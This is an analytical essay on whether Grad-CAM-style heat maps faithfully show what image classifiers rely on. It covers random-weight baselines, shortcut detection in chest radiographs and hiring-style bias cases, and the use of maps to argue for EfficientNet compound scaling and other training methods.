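An average drop of 25% is hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformative map would score. Cai therefore included RandomCAM, which gives each channel a random weight between −1 and 1 and otherwise builds the map in the usual way. The table shows the average drop over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with maps from the layer just before average pooling. For VGG-16, this is the layer before the pooling step that precedes the fully connected layers.

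| Network | RandomCAM | Grad-CAM | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.15 | 18.73 | 52.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.35 | 13.84 | 53.51 |
| ResNet-101 | 65.07 | 12.83 | 52.24 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.14 | 12.44 | 51.70 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 63.93 | 12.19 | 51.74 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.37 | 18.27 | 53.10 |
| VGG-16 | 72.39 | 22.67 | 49.72 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 69.13 | 24.95 | 44.18 |
| Swin-T | 73.23 | 31.89 | 41.34 |
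| Swin-S | 68.56 | 26.28 | 42.28 |
| Swin-B | 70.71 | 27.52 | 43.19 |
| Swin-L | 70.95 | 33.91 | 37.04 |

Grad-CAM beats random weights by a wide margin on every network in the table, which is good evidence that the class's weights pick out regions that help the network keep its prediction. On B0, brightness explains some of the margin but can't explain all of it. Grad-CAM's maps there had a total brightness of 25.98, compared with 16.70 for RandomCAM, so they left more of the photograph visible.

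Average drop can't be compared directly between networks, as the ResNet rows show. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, Grad-CAM's figure fell from 18.73% to 12.44%, and RandomCAM's fell by about as much, from 71.15% to 64.14%. The deeper networks may simply cope better with darkened photographs, whatever the map shows, so Grad-CAM's lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that their maps are more faithful.

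The choice of layer can remove Grad-CAM's advantage over random weights. For the Swin transformers, Cai also took maps from the first normalisation layer of the last block, before the final attention step. Grad-CAM's average drop on Swin-T was then 85.97%, worse than RandomCAM's 70.38%. Grad-CAM also did worse than RandomCAM on the three larger versions, including Swin-B (87.08% against 66.78%). Cai suggests that gradients poorly approximate the complicated attention step that follows this layer.

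Even in a convolutional network, a method can score well on one layer and badly on another. When Cai took VGG-16's maps from its last convolution instead, HiResCAM's average drop rose from 25.07% to 73.26%, close to RandomCAM's 74.95%. XGrad-CAM did worse than random weights, at 77.24%.

### Sharper maps can be less faithful

A compact heat map can misleadingly suggest that the network uses a small, specific detail, as Ahmed and Syfullah's results on hand signs show. Their Grad-CAM++ maps were tight around the fingers, while their Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. When they masked the photographs to leave only the highlighted region visible, the average drop in the network's confidence in the sign was 97.40% for Grad-CAM++ and 53.71% for Grad-CAM. Someone choosing by eye might still prefer Grad-CAM++, because the signs differ mainly in the position of the fingers.

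Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the network uses evidence from the whole hand and that the tight maps leave out part of it. Average drop alone can't establish this, since a map tends to score better when it leaves more of the photograph visible. The deletion and insertion tests are better evidence because they use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, and remove or restore the same number at each step for both methods. Grad-CAM did better on both tests, with 0.081 against 0.110 for deletion and 0.888 against 0.774 for insertion.

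The other two image collections give weaker support.

| Images | Average drop, Grad-CAM | Average drop, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | 53.71% | 97.40% |
| Tree bark | 6.64% | 35.21% |
| Crop disease | 41.5% | 61.6% |

For bark, the average drop for Grad-CAM++ was more than five times that for Grad-CAM, but the deletion scores were almost equal, at 0.306 and 0.298. The difference of 0.008 is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.154 between images that Ali and colleagues report for Grad-CAM. Much of the difference in average drop may therefore come from the size of the maps. On the crop images, the deletion test couldn't distinguish the maps from a useless one. The three studies share two authors and a procedure, so they don't count as independent confirmation.

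Cai's much larger test gives independent support on EfficientNet-B0, the network most relevant to the question of scaling. The Grad-CAM++ maps there were slightly smaller than the Grad-CAM maps, with a total brightness of 23.21 compared with 25.98. Their average drop was higher (30.42% compared with 24.95%), and removing their bright regions lowered the probability less (34.66% compared with 37.90%). A smaller map would by itself shift both measures in these directions, so the differences can't show that the Grad-CAM++ maps highlighted worse regions.

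On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM produced smaller maps than Grad-CAM++, with a total brightness of 38.42 compared with 41.16. Its average drop was also slightly lower, at 13.84% compared with 14.27%, even though this measure favours larger maps. A smaller map can therefore be the more faithful one, but the tests don't show that either smaller or larger maps are more faithful in general. The sharpness of a map can't replace a test of whether the network depends on what the map highlights.

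## Can the maps expose a classifier that relies on the wrong cue?

Researchers most often compute a heat map to check whether a classifier has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label is about. A map can help with this even if it fails some tests of faithfulness, as long as it leads researchers to suspect the right cue, which they can then test in another way.

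### Two shortcuts that maps helped to find

Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on their test images. Grad-CAM maps were bright over faces and hair, and the network labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The researchers then found that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network, which reached 90% on a more balanced test set. In the examples they published, the new maps were bright over white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

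The maps showed which parts of the image the network relied on, but not that it was using them to judge gender. A network could also rely on the face because nurses in the photographs wore caps or masks. The evidence for gender comes from the pattern of errors and the make-up of the training data. Retraining supports this explanation, although the researchers ran no control in which they replaced as many images without changing the gender balance. Comparing accuracy for men and women would have revealed the fault without a map, but only if someone had thought to check for gender.

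Maps have been less useful for measuring this kind of bias. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) tried to measure it for doctors and nurses without gender labels, by counting maps that seemed to show bias. One such measure greatly overestimated the bias of an unbiased network because the maps were imperfect.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) ran more checks on classifiers that seemed to recognise COVID-19 on chest radiographs. They suspected the training data before they drew any maps, because the 408 positive radiographs came from publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections would predict the label. They trained a DenseNet-121 on such data and tested it on radiographs from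 Spain, where it lost half of its predictive performance.

DeGrave and colleagues' maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the image corners, the diaphragm, or the markers that label the patient's left or right side. They made these maps with Expected Gradients, not class activation mapping. Expected Gradients follows the gradients as reference images gradually change into the radiograph, and gives every pixel a value. A class activation map on a 7 × 7 grid would have had more trouble picking out a small marker.

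They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which divided the first image's odds by about 280 and multiplied the second's by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that no random swap lowered the positive image's odds as much, and that only four raised the negative image's odds more. This is strong evidence that the network used the markers, though the figures come from one pair of images.

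They also trained a second kind of network to make negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. This network often added or removed markers, and the altered images reliably changed the classifier's prediction. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models and that architecture made little difference.

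DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing at a new hospital can't replace this kind of inspection, because some shortcuts work at both hospitals. For example, if men are more often positive at both, a network that can recognise a patient's sex will be more accurate at both by using it. Inspecting a few maps isn't enough either. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that a system can seem to behave well on a handful of radiographs when its problems become clear only over many.

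### What if nobody knows what to look for?

In both cases, poor test results or the way the data had been collected gave the researchers a reason to be suspicious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations help someone who has no such hint. They planted one of three cues in a single class of the training images: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue made it assign more than 85% of other images to that class, and as sound if none of the cues did so for more than 10%.

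They compared maps using a similarity score that is close to 0 for two random photographs and 1 for identical maps. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for the hospital tag, with the range across four kinds of map.

| Maps compared | Hand radiographs | Knee radiographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
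| Faulty network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Faulty and sound networks on tagged images | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Faulty and sound networks on images without the tag | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row shows that the maps can confirm a suspicion about a visible tag. The second row shows that they can also raise false alarms, because they highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps matched the tag better for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

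The last row represents a user who has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give this user no warning. Many of the scores are low, so the two networks' maps did differ, but two sound networks might differ just as much. A user with only one network also has no second set of maps to compare. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. Even if the maps contain the necessary information, a person still has to notice it.

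Adebayo and colleagues tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who saw only a faulty network's predictions gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, which average gradients over noisy copies of an image, gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The maps caused some doubt but didn't lead people to reject the network. The only group to reject it, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used a different tool, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user specifies.

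The main comparisons used pixel-level gradient maps, so they don't establish whether Grad-CAM can expose a wrong cue. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a small test of Grad-CAM on a network that had learned to associate a 5-pixel-wide white square in the corner with the label "automobile". The Grad-CAM map peaked inside the square's position on 100% of the images with the square and 92% of those without it. For a plain gradient map, the figures were 96% and 56%.

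The textbook treats the 92% as a success because the map reveals the shortcut even when the cue is absent. This is better than Adebayo and colleagues' results would suggest, but the square was always in the same corner, whereas the position of a real hospital tag varies. The peak also fell on a corner with nothing unusual in it, so a user might dismiss it as a flaw in the map. The textbook adds that such tools work only if the user knows to check.

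### Can a map reveal a wrong diagnosis?

Doctors might also use heat maps to decide whether to trust a particular prediction, which requires the map to be in the right place when the network is right. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared maps from seven methods with outlines drawn by radiologists for ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% lower than that of a second group of radiologists. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

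The network was very good at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Its area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.969, meaning that a random image with a device had a 96.9% chance of scoring higher than a random image without one. Yet the peak of the map fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. Saporta and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether the network or the map causes such misses. A doctor who rejected every prediction with a misplaced peak would discard many correct ones.

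Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps can identify a classifier's errors when it is used at a new hospital. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested both on 21,834 other radiographs from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each of 12 findings per radiograph, or fewer at Stanford. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks reported as present were false positives, so there were many errors to detect.

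For each decision, they measured how concentrated the map was on the chest by dividing the share of the map's brightness inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. They call this ratio enrichment. If the chest fills half of the image and contains 80% of the brightness, the enrichment is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image scores 1.

They compared enrichment with two signs of confidence that need no map. One is the margin, which is how far the network's score lies from the threshold for reporting a finding. The other is how closely the network's probabilities for the radiograph and its mirror image agree. They also fitted formulas combining these signs, with and without enrichment, on half of the NIH test patients. The table shows how well each measure separated true from false positives on the remaining patients and at the other hospitals. A score of 0.5 is no better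 than chance.

| Network and hospital | Margin | Enrichment | Margin and mirror agreement | Both, plus enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
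| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment added almost nothing, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 at any hospital. For DenseNet in Hanoi, it made the formula worse. At the NIH, among predictions of similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the fitted formula rated such predictions as less likely to be correct. In Hanoi, predictions with more concentrated maps were more often correct. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the different mix of findings at the two sites. Refitting the formula on Hanoi data corrected the direction but still gave no clear improvement for reported findings.

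The maps failed because they looked as plausible for wrong predictions as for right ones. A confident false positive needs strong evidence somewhere in the image, and on a chest radiograph that evidence is usually in the chest. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet's reported findings had a poorly placed map (enrichment below 1), but 64% of its reported findings at the NIH were false positives. Even if every prediction with a poorly placed map was wrong, about 63% of the rest would be wrong too.

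The maps also could not show some of the worst errors. At Stanford, DenseNet's detection rate for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although the model still ranked patients with edema above most others. The threshold for reporting edema no longer suited the new hospital, so Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting thresholds on local cases.

Their measure is crude, because a map on the wrong lung counts as well placed. They also didn't ask radiologists to use the maps, so a person might still notice errors that the enrichment score misses. But they cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations failed to offset the harm from a systematically biased model. Their own study doesn't test whether maps can uncover shortcuts, since a network can reach the right answer through a shortcut, or the wrong one even when it uses the correct part of the image.

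### Why a map on the object doesn't clear the model

A bright background in the map is a reason to investigate. It may be harmless, because a cell in the background can respond to the object through its large receptive field. But it suggests specific tests, such as covering a marker or replacing the scenery.

A map that is bright over the object is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the shortcut can be on the object itself. The maps that exposed the bias in the doctor and nurse classifier were bright over people's faces, so checking only whether they fell on the person or the background would have missed it.

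Ali and colleagues faced a similar problem with their tree-bark classifier. They had photographed trees in only four districts of Bangladesh, so the network could have learned to recognise the place instead of the species. They concluded that it hadn't, because the maps were bright on the trunks. But they report that the bark of a single species varies with soil, humidity and exposure, and that some of the species grow only in certain districts, so the network could still have recognised the place from the trunk. Testing it on trees from a district absent from its training data would be a better check.

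Other cues have no particular location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined COVID-19 datasets using networks that were each trained to detect one shortcut. In COVIDx, a widely available dataset, image sharpness and contrast alone helped separate positive from negative radiographs. A classifier that relied on sharpness could measure it at the edges of the ribs and lungs, and its map would look medically sensible.

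A cue can also be too small for the map's grid. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) studies a network that searches radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial technology. The signals may be only one or two frequency channels wide, but each cell of the last layer's 8 × 8 map covers 32 channels. The study therefore takes its maps from an earlier layer, though even there each cell covers 16 channels. It isolates a signal's effect by subtracting the map of the original data from the map of the same data with an artificial signal added.

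Finally, the background can influence the cells over the object. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) shows this with photographs of cats and dogs in which the background predicted the species during training. The maps concentrated on the animals, but the networks still depended strongly on the background. Setpal and Liu's bird classifier, which did badly when they swapped the backgrounds, was a milder case.

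Reviews that find well-placed maps therefore offer limited reassurance, especially if they leave out the network's mistakes. For *PulmoX-Net*, a classifier of lung disease, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps, all from correctly classified radiographs, and judged that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. Without maps from misclassified radiographs, the review can't show whether a correct answer is more likely when the map is well placed. The finding that 9% of the maps highlighted visible artefacts is more useful, because researchers can remove those artefacts and see whether the predictions change.

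*Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM* (2026) runs this kind of test on video clips. The researchers looked at maps for 20 clips to find regions that were often bright, then blurred the suspected region throughout the test set. For comparison, they blurred a random region of the same size. If accuracy fell more when the suspected region was blurred, that would show that the network used it, and a person could then judge whether it should. They still couldn't rule out a shortcut, because the maps for three-point shots were also faintly bright over the crowd.

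Inspecting maps one at a time is slow, and Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) object in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* that it assumes people can see the cue. They instead train a second network to predict a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, and compare how it and the diagnostic classifier rank the regions of the image. If regions that matter for predicting sex also tend to matter for the diagnosis, they may contain a shortcut. This method can reveal patterns that nobody would notice on a single radiograph, but someone still has to decide which attributes to suspect.

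## How are the maps used to argue for a scaling or training method?

Researchers usually inspect a single classifier's maps to find faults, but those who propose a new network or training method often use maps to argue for its strengths. They print maps from several networks side by side and point out that the new network's maps are brighter over the relevant parts of the image, as Tan and Le did for compound scaling.

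### The EfficientNet figure

EfficientNets were more accurate than other networks that used similar amounts of computation, but this could have been due to compound scaling or to the design of B0, which came from an automated search. To separate the two effects, Tan and Le enlarged B0 in four ways, producing four networks that used roughly the same amount of computation as each other.

| Network | Operations per image | Top-1 accuracy | Gain over B0 |
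|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 0.4 billion | 77.3% | |
| Depth × 4 | 1.8 billion | 79.0% | 1.7 points |
| Width × 2 | 1.8 billion | 78.9% | 1.6 points |
| Resolution × 2 | 1.9 billion | 79.1% | 1.8 points |
| Compound: depth × 1.4, width × 1.2, resolution × 1.3 | 1.8 billion | 81.1% | 3.8 points |

The compound network gained more than twice as much as any of the others. To understand why, Tan and Le drew class activation maps from all five networks. Their figure shows two photographs, labelled "bakeshop" and "maze", with five maps for each. They write that the compound network tends to focus on "more relevant regions with more object details", while the others either lack detail or miss some of the objects.

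Tan and Le picked the images at random from ImageNet's validation set. They don't say how they rescaled the maps for display, or whether each map is for the photograph's true class or the class the network predicted. If one of the networks misclassified the maze photograph, its maps for the true and predicted classes could look quite different.

### From the maps to an explanation

Tan and Le don't set out their argument step by step. For the figure to help explain the gain in accuracy, four statements have to be true:

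1. Each map shows what its network relies on.
2. The compound network's maps cover more of the relevant objects, in more detail, than the other maps.
3. The two photographs are typical of the images the networks classify.
4. Covering more of the objects is part of the reason the compound network is more accurate.

Tan and Le cite Zhou and colleagues for the claim that a map shows what a network relies on. Zhou and colleagues describe a map as indicating the "discriminative image regions used by the CNN". The raw maps divide each class score exactly among the cells, but they don't establish which pixels the networks need. Tan and Le could have tested that by covering parts of the photographs, but they report no such test.

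Tan and Le base their claim about coverage and detail on looking at the maps. They don't define a relevant region, and it is hard to say what one would be for these two classes. In a bakery, the bread, the counter and the sign over the door could all count, and a maze can fill the whole picture. Coverage and detail are also different properties. A map can cover an entire object with one shapeless blob, or closely follow the outline of a single part. Tan and Le could have measured coverage on thousands of images, because ImageNet provides boxes around the objects in its validation images.

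Choosing the photographs at random stops researchers from picking the most flattering ones, but two photographs are too few to show what is typical. If the compound network's map looked best on only half of all images, it would look best on both of two random images a quarter of the time. Even if it looked best on only 22% of images, this would happen about one time in 20. Both classes are also places, while most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are animals or objects. The evidence for a place is often spread over the whole picture, so a wide map may suit a maze better than a duck.

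Random images are also a poor way to find out why one network is more accurate than another. The compound network leads the next best by 2.0 points, or a net 1,000 of the 50,000 validation images. The two networks probably differ on more images than that, but on most images they are likely to be both right or both wrong. Maps of those images can't show why one network succeeded where the other failed. Tan and Le could have sampled at random from the images that only one of the networks classified correctly.

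The paper gives no evidence that wider coverage causes higher accuracy. A more accurate network might respond to more of an object without needing the extra parts to classify it. The aim of localisation is to cover the whole object, as Choe and colleagues note, but a classifier may need only the head to recognise a duck. The five networks' maps can also differ for technical reasons, such as the size of the map grid.

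### The figure as an illustration

The accuracy result doesn't depend on the maps. With 50,000 validation images, the choice of images adds an uncertainty of about 0.2 points to each network's accuracy. Differences between training runs may matter more. Tan and Le report 81.7% for B3 and 81.1% for the compound network, although the two have nearly the same scaling factors and use the same amount of computation. That 0.6-point difference is still much smaller than the compound network's 2.0-point lead.

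Tan and Le also scaled B0 to a range of sizes by each method, and compound scaling was up to 2.5 percentage points more accurate. On MobileNetV1, an older network for phones, compound scaling reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 74.2% for scaling width alone and 72.7% for scaling resolution alone, with about the same amount of computation. The evidence that compound scaling improves accuracy would be just as strong without the class activation maps.

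There is a good case for using the figure as an illustration. The five networks come from one baseline, and the four enlarged ones use almost the same computation, so the comparison between scaling methods doesn't mix different designs or amounts of computation. The maps also come from the same networks as the reported accuracies, and they fit Tan and Le's intuition that compound scaling helps a network use the finer patterns in a larger image. The figure shows what this might look like and suggests a hypothesis to test on more images. It misleads readers who take it as evidence for that hypothesis, which is easy to do because Tan and Le introduce the maps to help explain why their method is better.

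### Similar arguments for other methods

Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) used class activation maps to argue for CutMix, a training method that pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each image occupies. They compared it with Cutout, which blanks out a rectangle, and Mixup, which blends two whole images. Their figure combines photographs of a Saint Bernard and a miniature poodle and shows a map for each breed. The maps pick out both dogs with CutMix but are less clear with Mixup, which Yun and colleagues interpret as confusion about which cues to use.

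However, all of these maps come from one ordinary ResNet-50. Yun and colleagues did this to isolate the effect of the altered image, but it means the maps can't show what a network learns from training with CutMix. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 with each method and measured how often it classified ImageNet images correctly and how often it also located the object correctly.

| Training method | Classification accuracy | Localisation accuracy |
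|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 46.3% |
| Mixup | 77.4% | 45.8% |
| Cutout | 77.1% | 46.7% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 47.3% |

CutMix did best on both classification and localisation, which fits the idea that a network classifies better when it uses more of the object. But Mixup raised classification accuracy by 1.1 points while lowering localisation by 0.5, so classification can improve without better maps. In Choe and colleagues' comparison, CutMix was one of the five later methods that barely improved on CAM.

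Researchers make similar comparisons for attention modules, small additions to a network that multiply its feature maps by learned factors to give some channels or positions more weight. In *CBAM*, Woo, Park and colleagues (2018) compared Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary ResNet-50, one with squeeze-and-excitation and one with their own module, which adjusts both channels and positions. They printed each network's probability for the class beside its map, so readers can see how confident each prediction was. They concluded that their network's maps covered the target objects better.

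Woo and colleagues also surveyed 25 people. For each of 50 images, they showed the brightest regions of the maps from the ordinary network and from their own, and asked which region seemed more typical of the class. People chose the new network's regions more often. This is better evidence than a few printed examples, but it measures what looks convincing to people, who can't see what the network used. The survey also included only images that both networks had classified correctly, so it can't explain why the new module reduced the error rate from 24.56% to 22.66%.

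In *A World Model of Radiologist Reading for Medical Image Representation Learning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used recordings of radiologists' eye movements to train a network called GazeWorld. The network was trained to take the image patches a radiologist had already looked at and predict the features of the next one. Li and colleagues compared its Grad-CAM maps for seven chest radiograph findings with maps from two earlier methods, EGMA and GLoRIA. They describe GazeWorld's maps as "more concentrated" over the relevant anatomy, but add that the comparison is not a formal test of localisation.

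They could have measured this for at least two findings, because one of the three datasets they used to test diagnosis has boxes around signs of pneumonia, and another has outlines of pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung. As with EfficientNet, the main result doesn't need the maps. With 1% of the training labels from a third dataset, GazeWorld had an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.712 for EGMA, which used the same type of network, starting weights and eye-movement data.

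Li and colleagues see concentrated maps as a strength, whereas Tan and Le favor maps that capture all the objects. Both could be right, because a sign of disease may occupy a small part of a radiograph and a maze may fill a photograph. But unless researchers decide beforehand what a good map should look like, they can call either a wider or a narrower map an improvement.

### Measuring overlap with the object

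Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, criticise recent papers for judging maps without measuring them, since this can favour methods whose maps only look convincing. They also object to a common test that counts a map as correct if its brightest pixel is on the object, because it ignores bright areas elsewhere. They instead measure intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map's bright region and the object's mask, divided by the total area the two cover. A score of 100 means the region and the mask match exactly.

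Their own method, CAMAL, uses the masks during training. For each image, it computes the map's average brightness inside the mask, α, and outside it, β, and adds a multiple of β − α to the quantity that training minimises. β − α is −0.5 for a map with an average brightness of 0.8 on the object and 0.3 elsewhere, and 0 for an evenly bright map, so training favours the first map.

Hundal and colleagues compared this with training on approximate regions from the image-and-text model CLIP. The table shows the overlap for EfficientNet-B0, averaged over ten splits of the data into training and test images.

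| Images | Trained with CLIP's regions | Trained with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 2.6 | 35.9 |
| Pets | 4.4 | 71.3 |
| Flowers | 9.6 | 71.7 |

The other five networks they tested also showed large differences. But the method trains the maps to match the masks, so a high overlap mainly shows that this training worked on new images, not that the network bases its decision on the object. Hundal and colleagues measured that reliance separately and report an improvement of more than 35% over recent work. They describe performance on new images only as improved or comparable, so even a very large increase in overlap didn't reliably make the networks more accurate.

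### Measuring how much of the image a network responds to

Chen, Song and colleagues (2021), in *See More for Scene*, measured maps over whole validation sets and then tried to widen them. They first averaged the last layer's feature maps over all channels to get one value per cell. They call the cells with values above the map's mean the focus area, and its share of the image is the coverage ratio.

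In the earlier 2 × 2 example, the two channels were (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Their average is (2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a mean of 1, so the focus area is the top left cell and the coverage ratio is 25%. This calculation doesn't use the class weights, so the focus area is the same for every class. It shows where the network responds strongly, whether or not that response supports the label.

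The focus area also depends on how uneven the map is. In a four-cell map with values of 10, 9, 9 and 0, the mean is 7 and the focus area covers three cells. If only the first value rises, to 100, the mean becomes 29.5 and the focus area shrinks to one cell.

Chen and colleagues combined the validation sets of ImageNet and Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, into a set of 86,500 images. Networks trained on Places365 generally had larger focus areas than those trained on ImageNet, as one would expect if recognising a scene requires evidence from more of the image. This is another reason not to generalise from two scenes, a bakeshop and a maze, to the rest of ImageNet.

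They also compared two ways of training. One crops every training image to about 76% of its area, and the other takes random crops of between 8% and 100%. The fixed crop led to larger focus areas. The results varied too little across three repeated runs with ResNet-18 on Places365 to change this finding (see the paper's *Appendix*). The table shows the accuracy of the networks.

| Network and dataset | Fixed crop, larger focus area | Random crop, smaller focus area |
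|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 68.80% | 69.93% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.72% | 75.78% |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 54.36% | 54.30% |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 55.53% | 55.75% |

On ImageNet, the training method with larger focus areas was about 1.1 points less accurate for both networks. On Places365, the two methods had similar accuracy. The methods also differed in other training settings, so these results don't isolate the effect of the focus area, but they show that a network that responds to more of the image isn't necessarily more accurate.

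Chen and colleagues then tried to enlarge the focus area directly. During training, they computed a class activation map for the network's predicted class, erased the brightest part of the image and trained the network to give similar probabilities for the erased and original images. To do this, the network has to use parts of the image that it would otherwise not use. On Places365, accuracy rose by 0.76 to 1.44 points for the five networks they tested, and focus areas generally grew too. This is the best evidence here that making a network use more of the image can improve its accuracy.

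But the networks with the largest focus areas were not always the most accurate. Taking the map from a 7 × 7 grid enlarged the focus areas more than taking it from a 14 × 14 grid, but ResNet-34 was less accurate with the 7 × 7 grid on a smaller version of Places365 (49.77% compared with 50.72%). With the 14 × 14 grid, ResNet-50's focus area hardly changed, but its accuracy rose from 49.66% to 50.92%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge finding no linear relationship between the change in focus area and the change in accuracy.

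On ImageNet, the method lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.93% to 69.57%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the difference between scenes and objects. The drop is small, and they report no focus areas for the ImageNet network trained this way, so it isn't strong evidence that wider coverage does harm. The result also doesn't support the idea that wider coverage explains higher accuracy on ImageNet, the dataset Tan and Le used.

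In the *Appendix*, Chen and colleagues describe trying to explain their method by the effective receptive field, the area of the image that has a real influence on a cell. In one version of the method, this area grew in three networks but stayed similar or shrank in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. They preferred the focus area because its results were more consistent. Choosing a measure this way is reasonable, but it makes the agreement between the focus area and their method less surprising than if they had chosen the measure in advance.

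They also printed four photographs for which their training method changed the network's answer, including two where it made the answer wrong.

| Photograph | Coverage ratio before | Coverage ratio after | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water park | 47.5% | 52.4% | Restaurant | Water park |
| Corridor | 46.1% | 53.1% | Sauna | Corridor |
| Badlands | 50.2% | 43.1% | Badlands | Desert road |
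| Candy store | 47.5% | 53.6% | Candy store | Clothing store |

In the candy store, the focus area grew by about as much as in the water park and the corridor, but the network changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger area included confusing items on the shelves. A figure with only the water park and the corridor would suggest that a larger focus area leads to the right answer.

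## What else differs between heat maps from differently scaled networks?

Two networks can produce different heat maps of the same photograph even if they rely on the same parts of it. Enlarging a network can change the number of cells in its map, the area each cell responds to, the size of objects in pixels and the confidence of the predictions. Each enlarged network also needs its own training run, and two runs of the same design can produce different maps. These differences affect the comparison of five EfficientNets in Tan and Le's figure, sometimes in favour of compound scaling and sometimes against it.

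### The number of cells in the map

An EfficientNet halves the width and height of its input five times, rounding up, so doubling the resolution gives a 14 × 14 grid instead of 7 × 7. The compound network's resolution factor of 1.3 gives an input of about 291 pixels, but Tan and Le pair this factor with 299 pixels elsewhere in their paper. Both sizes produce a 10 × 10 grid. For example, 299 shrinks to 150, 75, 38, 19 and then 10.

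| Network | Input width | Grid | Cells | Share of the image per cell | Closest two separate peaks, as a share of image width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 224 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 2.0% | 29% |
| Depth × 4 | 224 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 2.0% | 29% |
| Width × 2 | 224 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 2.0% | 29% |
| Compound | 299 | 10 × 10 | 100 | 1.0% | 20% |
| Resolution × 2 | 448 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 0.5% | 14% |

A finer grid can show more detail regardless of what the network relies on. Two bright spots in the same row look separate only if a darker cell lies between them, so their centres must be at least two cells apart. For example, two loaves in a bakery that lie a fifth of the picture's width apart could appear as two spots on the compound network's map but would merge into one on B0's. A viewer might conclude that the compound network had found more objects.

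Zhou and colleagues' altered GoogLeNet misclassified more images than the original but had better maps. Its maps had a 14 × 14 grid instead of 7 × 7, and its top-1 localisation error was 56.40%, compared with 60.09% for the original. Among the images that each network labelled correctly, the altered network's box was right for 67.1% and the original's for 58.6%. The finer grid may not explain the whole difference, because the altered network differed in other ways too. But since maps can improve while accuracy falls, better maps are weak evidence of why a network is more accurate.

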